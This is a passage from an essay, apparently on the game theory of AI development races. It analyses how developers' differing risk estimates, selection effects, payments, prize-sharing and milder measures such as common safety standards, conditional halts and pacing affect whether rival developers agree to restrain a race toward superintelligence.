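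Besides checking compliance, international institutions can, as Oye notes, gather and distribute information that changes how states understand their own interests. An inspectorate that published every serious failure of control might therefore convince some governments that the danger was serious, even if they had joined only to watch their rivals. It could also convince them that the danger was small, which would give them good reason to leave.

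But people may disagree about what would count as evidence. At the October 2026 meeting, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in computer systems to ensuring that the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes: an AI much like today's but better at hacking and proving theorems, one that ran factories and robots, or one whose thinking humans could not follow at all. Better computer security would reassure members who pictured the first outcome but not those who pictured the last. Two developers who plan to settle their disagreement by waiting for evidence need to say beforehand which results would change their minds.

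### Why beliefs may resist evidence

A company that has spent billions on racing has a financial reason to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. Its executives may honestly reach that view because they examine bad news more critically than good news and hire people who share their confidence.

Selection can have the same effect even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk at 1 per cent and 20 put it at 20 per cent, for an average of 4.8 per cent. If the worried ones resign, as Jacob Coxon did, the average falls to 1 per cent without any new evidence. With the values in the example, a company that acted on its researchers' average opinion would have moved from a prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. Selection also affects which companies exist, since people who expect a catastrophe are less likely to found an AI company.

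Sharing information doesn't always fix this. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Bostrom and colleagues point out that real people start with different probabilities, and that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Fully informed people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile.

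But the sceptics may be right, and their persistent doubt doesn't prove that they are biased. Safety researchers are also a selected group, since people who see little danger seldom make it their career, and some depend on funding from people who share their concern. Developers may also know things about their own systems that outsiders don't. If the true risk is 1 per cent, an enforced halt lowers each developer's payoff by 0.16 for no good reason and delays any benefits to the public.

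A regulator has to weigh both possible mistakes. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 20 per cent. Its estimate of the risk is then 2.9 per cent, which is slightly above the deadlock limit, so it would narrowly prefer a halt even though it largely agrees with the sceptics and counts only the developers' payoffs. If it were 95 per cent confident in the sceptics, its estimate would be just under 2 per cent and it would let the race continue. The answer is sensitive to the values of victory, defeat and doom, which the regulator would also have to guess.

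### Paying for restraint

A developer that can't be persuaded might still accept payment to halt. The developer at 1 per cent needs at least 0.16 to be as well off under an enforced halt as in a mutual race. Its rival at 20 per cent gains 1.60 from the halt, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off by their own estimates. A rival at 5 per cent gains only 0.21, which leaves little room for a bargain. Two developers at 1 per cent would both lose from the halt, so neither would pay the other to accept it, but third parties who feared the race could pay both.

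Payment doesn't remove the need for enforcement. A developer that has taken 0.5 to stop can still gain 0.90 by racing in secret while its rival holds back. The buyer therefore has to make payment conditional on verified restraint, and the payment has to exceed 0.90 if it is the only incentive. A reward of that size gives the developer the same reason to hold back as an equal penalty, but the developer consents to the reward because it leaves the developer better off.

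Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) study penalties for unsafe developers and rewards for safe ones in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* summarises this research. Penalties can slow unsafe developers or hold back useful innovation. In several scenarios, rewards can speed up development while keeping it safe. In a race to superintelligence, faster development may itself be the problem, so a reward would have to depend on how fast developers move as well as on the precautions they take.

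Rewards also give developers a reason to bluff. A developer that puts the risk at 5 per cent would accept a halt without compensation, but it could claim to put the risk at 1 per cent to get paid. Payments could even attract new companies that enter the race to be paid to leave it.

Rivals could instead promise to share the prize. Suppose the winner must share it so that each developer gets 0.25 if nobody loses control. Neither then has a reason to hurry just to beat the other. At a risk of 5 per cent, racing is worth −0.21 whether one developer races or both do, and a mutual halt becomes stable. At 1 per cent, racing is worth 0.16 in either case, which is still better than a halt. So a promise to share the prize can solve a prisoner's dilemma but not this deadlock. It also depends on the winner keeping its word, and there may be nobody who can enforce the promise.

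### Milder restraint

A developer that refuses a halt may still accept a weaker agreement. It could adopt a common safety standard that halves the risk but lowers each developer's payoff by 0.03 through delay and precautions. Or it could agree now that everyone will stop if a test reveals serious danger. Suppose the test would reveal such danger 60 per cent of the time if the race were going to end in a loss of control, and 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. Each developer would then value the options as follows.

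| Judged risk | Mutual race | Common standard | Halt only if the test fails | Halt now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.60 | −0.71 | −0.53 | 0 |

All three developers, including the one that would refuse to halt now, prefer either form of milder restraint to the race. That developer favours the conditional halt because a failed test would raise its estimate of the danger from 1 to about 11 per cent, at which point it would want to stop anyway. It expects the test to fail less than 6 per cent of the time. But it has to accept the test as good evidence before anyone knows the result. If it thought the test was equally likely to fail whether or not there was danger, it would see the agreement as a random chance of losing the race's benefits and would refuse.

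Both agreements still need enforcement, because a developer might cheat on the standard or carry on after a failed test. Oye describes how dividing a large reduction in arms into small steps can make cheating less tempting, since each side risks little at a time. Dividing a halt into steps would help two developers that want to halt but don't trust each other. It would not persuade a developer that doesn't want a halt, although that developer might take the first few steps if it thought they were worthwhile in themselves.

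Pacing, which lets capabilities grow only as fast as safety research does, is another milder form of restraint. Its cost depends on how fast that research moves, and Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety favours pacing. If faster progress raised the growth of profits under pacing from 2 to 3 per cent a year in the earlier example, firms would prefer the race only if the annual risk were below 1 per cent, instead of below 2 per cent. Governments can fund safety research without the developers' consent, but funding alone can't guarantee restraint, since Fudenberg and Koh also find that a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

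The measures that developers would agree to still leave some danger. If the developer that puts the risk at 20 per cent is right, the common standard leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the conditional halt leaves 8 per cent. That developer would most like to stop now, but it prefers either measure to continuing the race.
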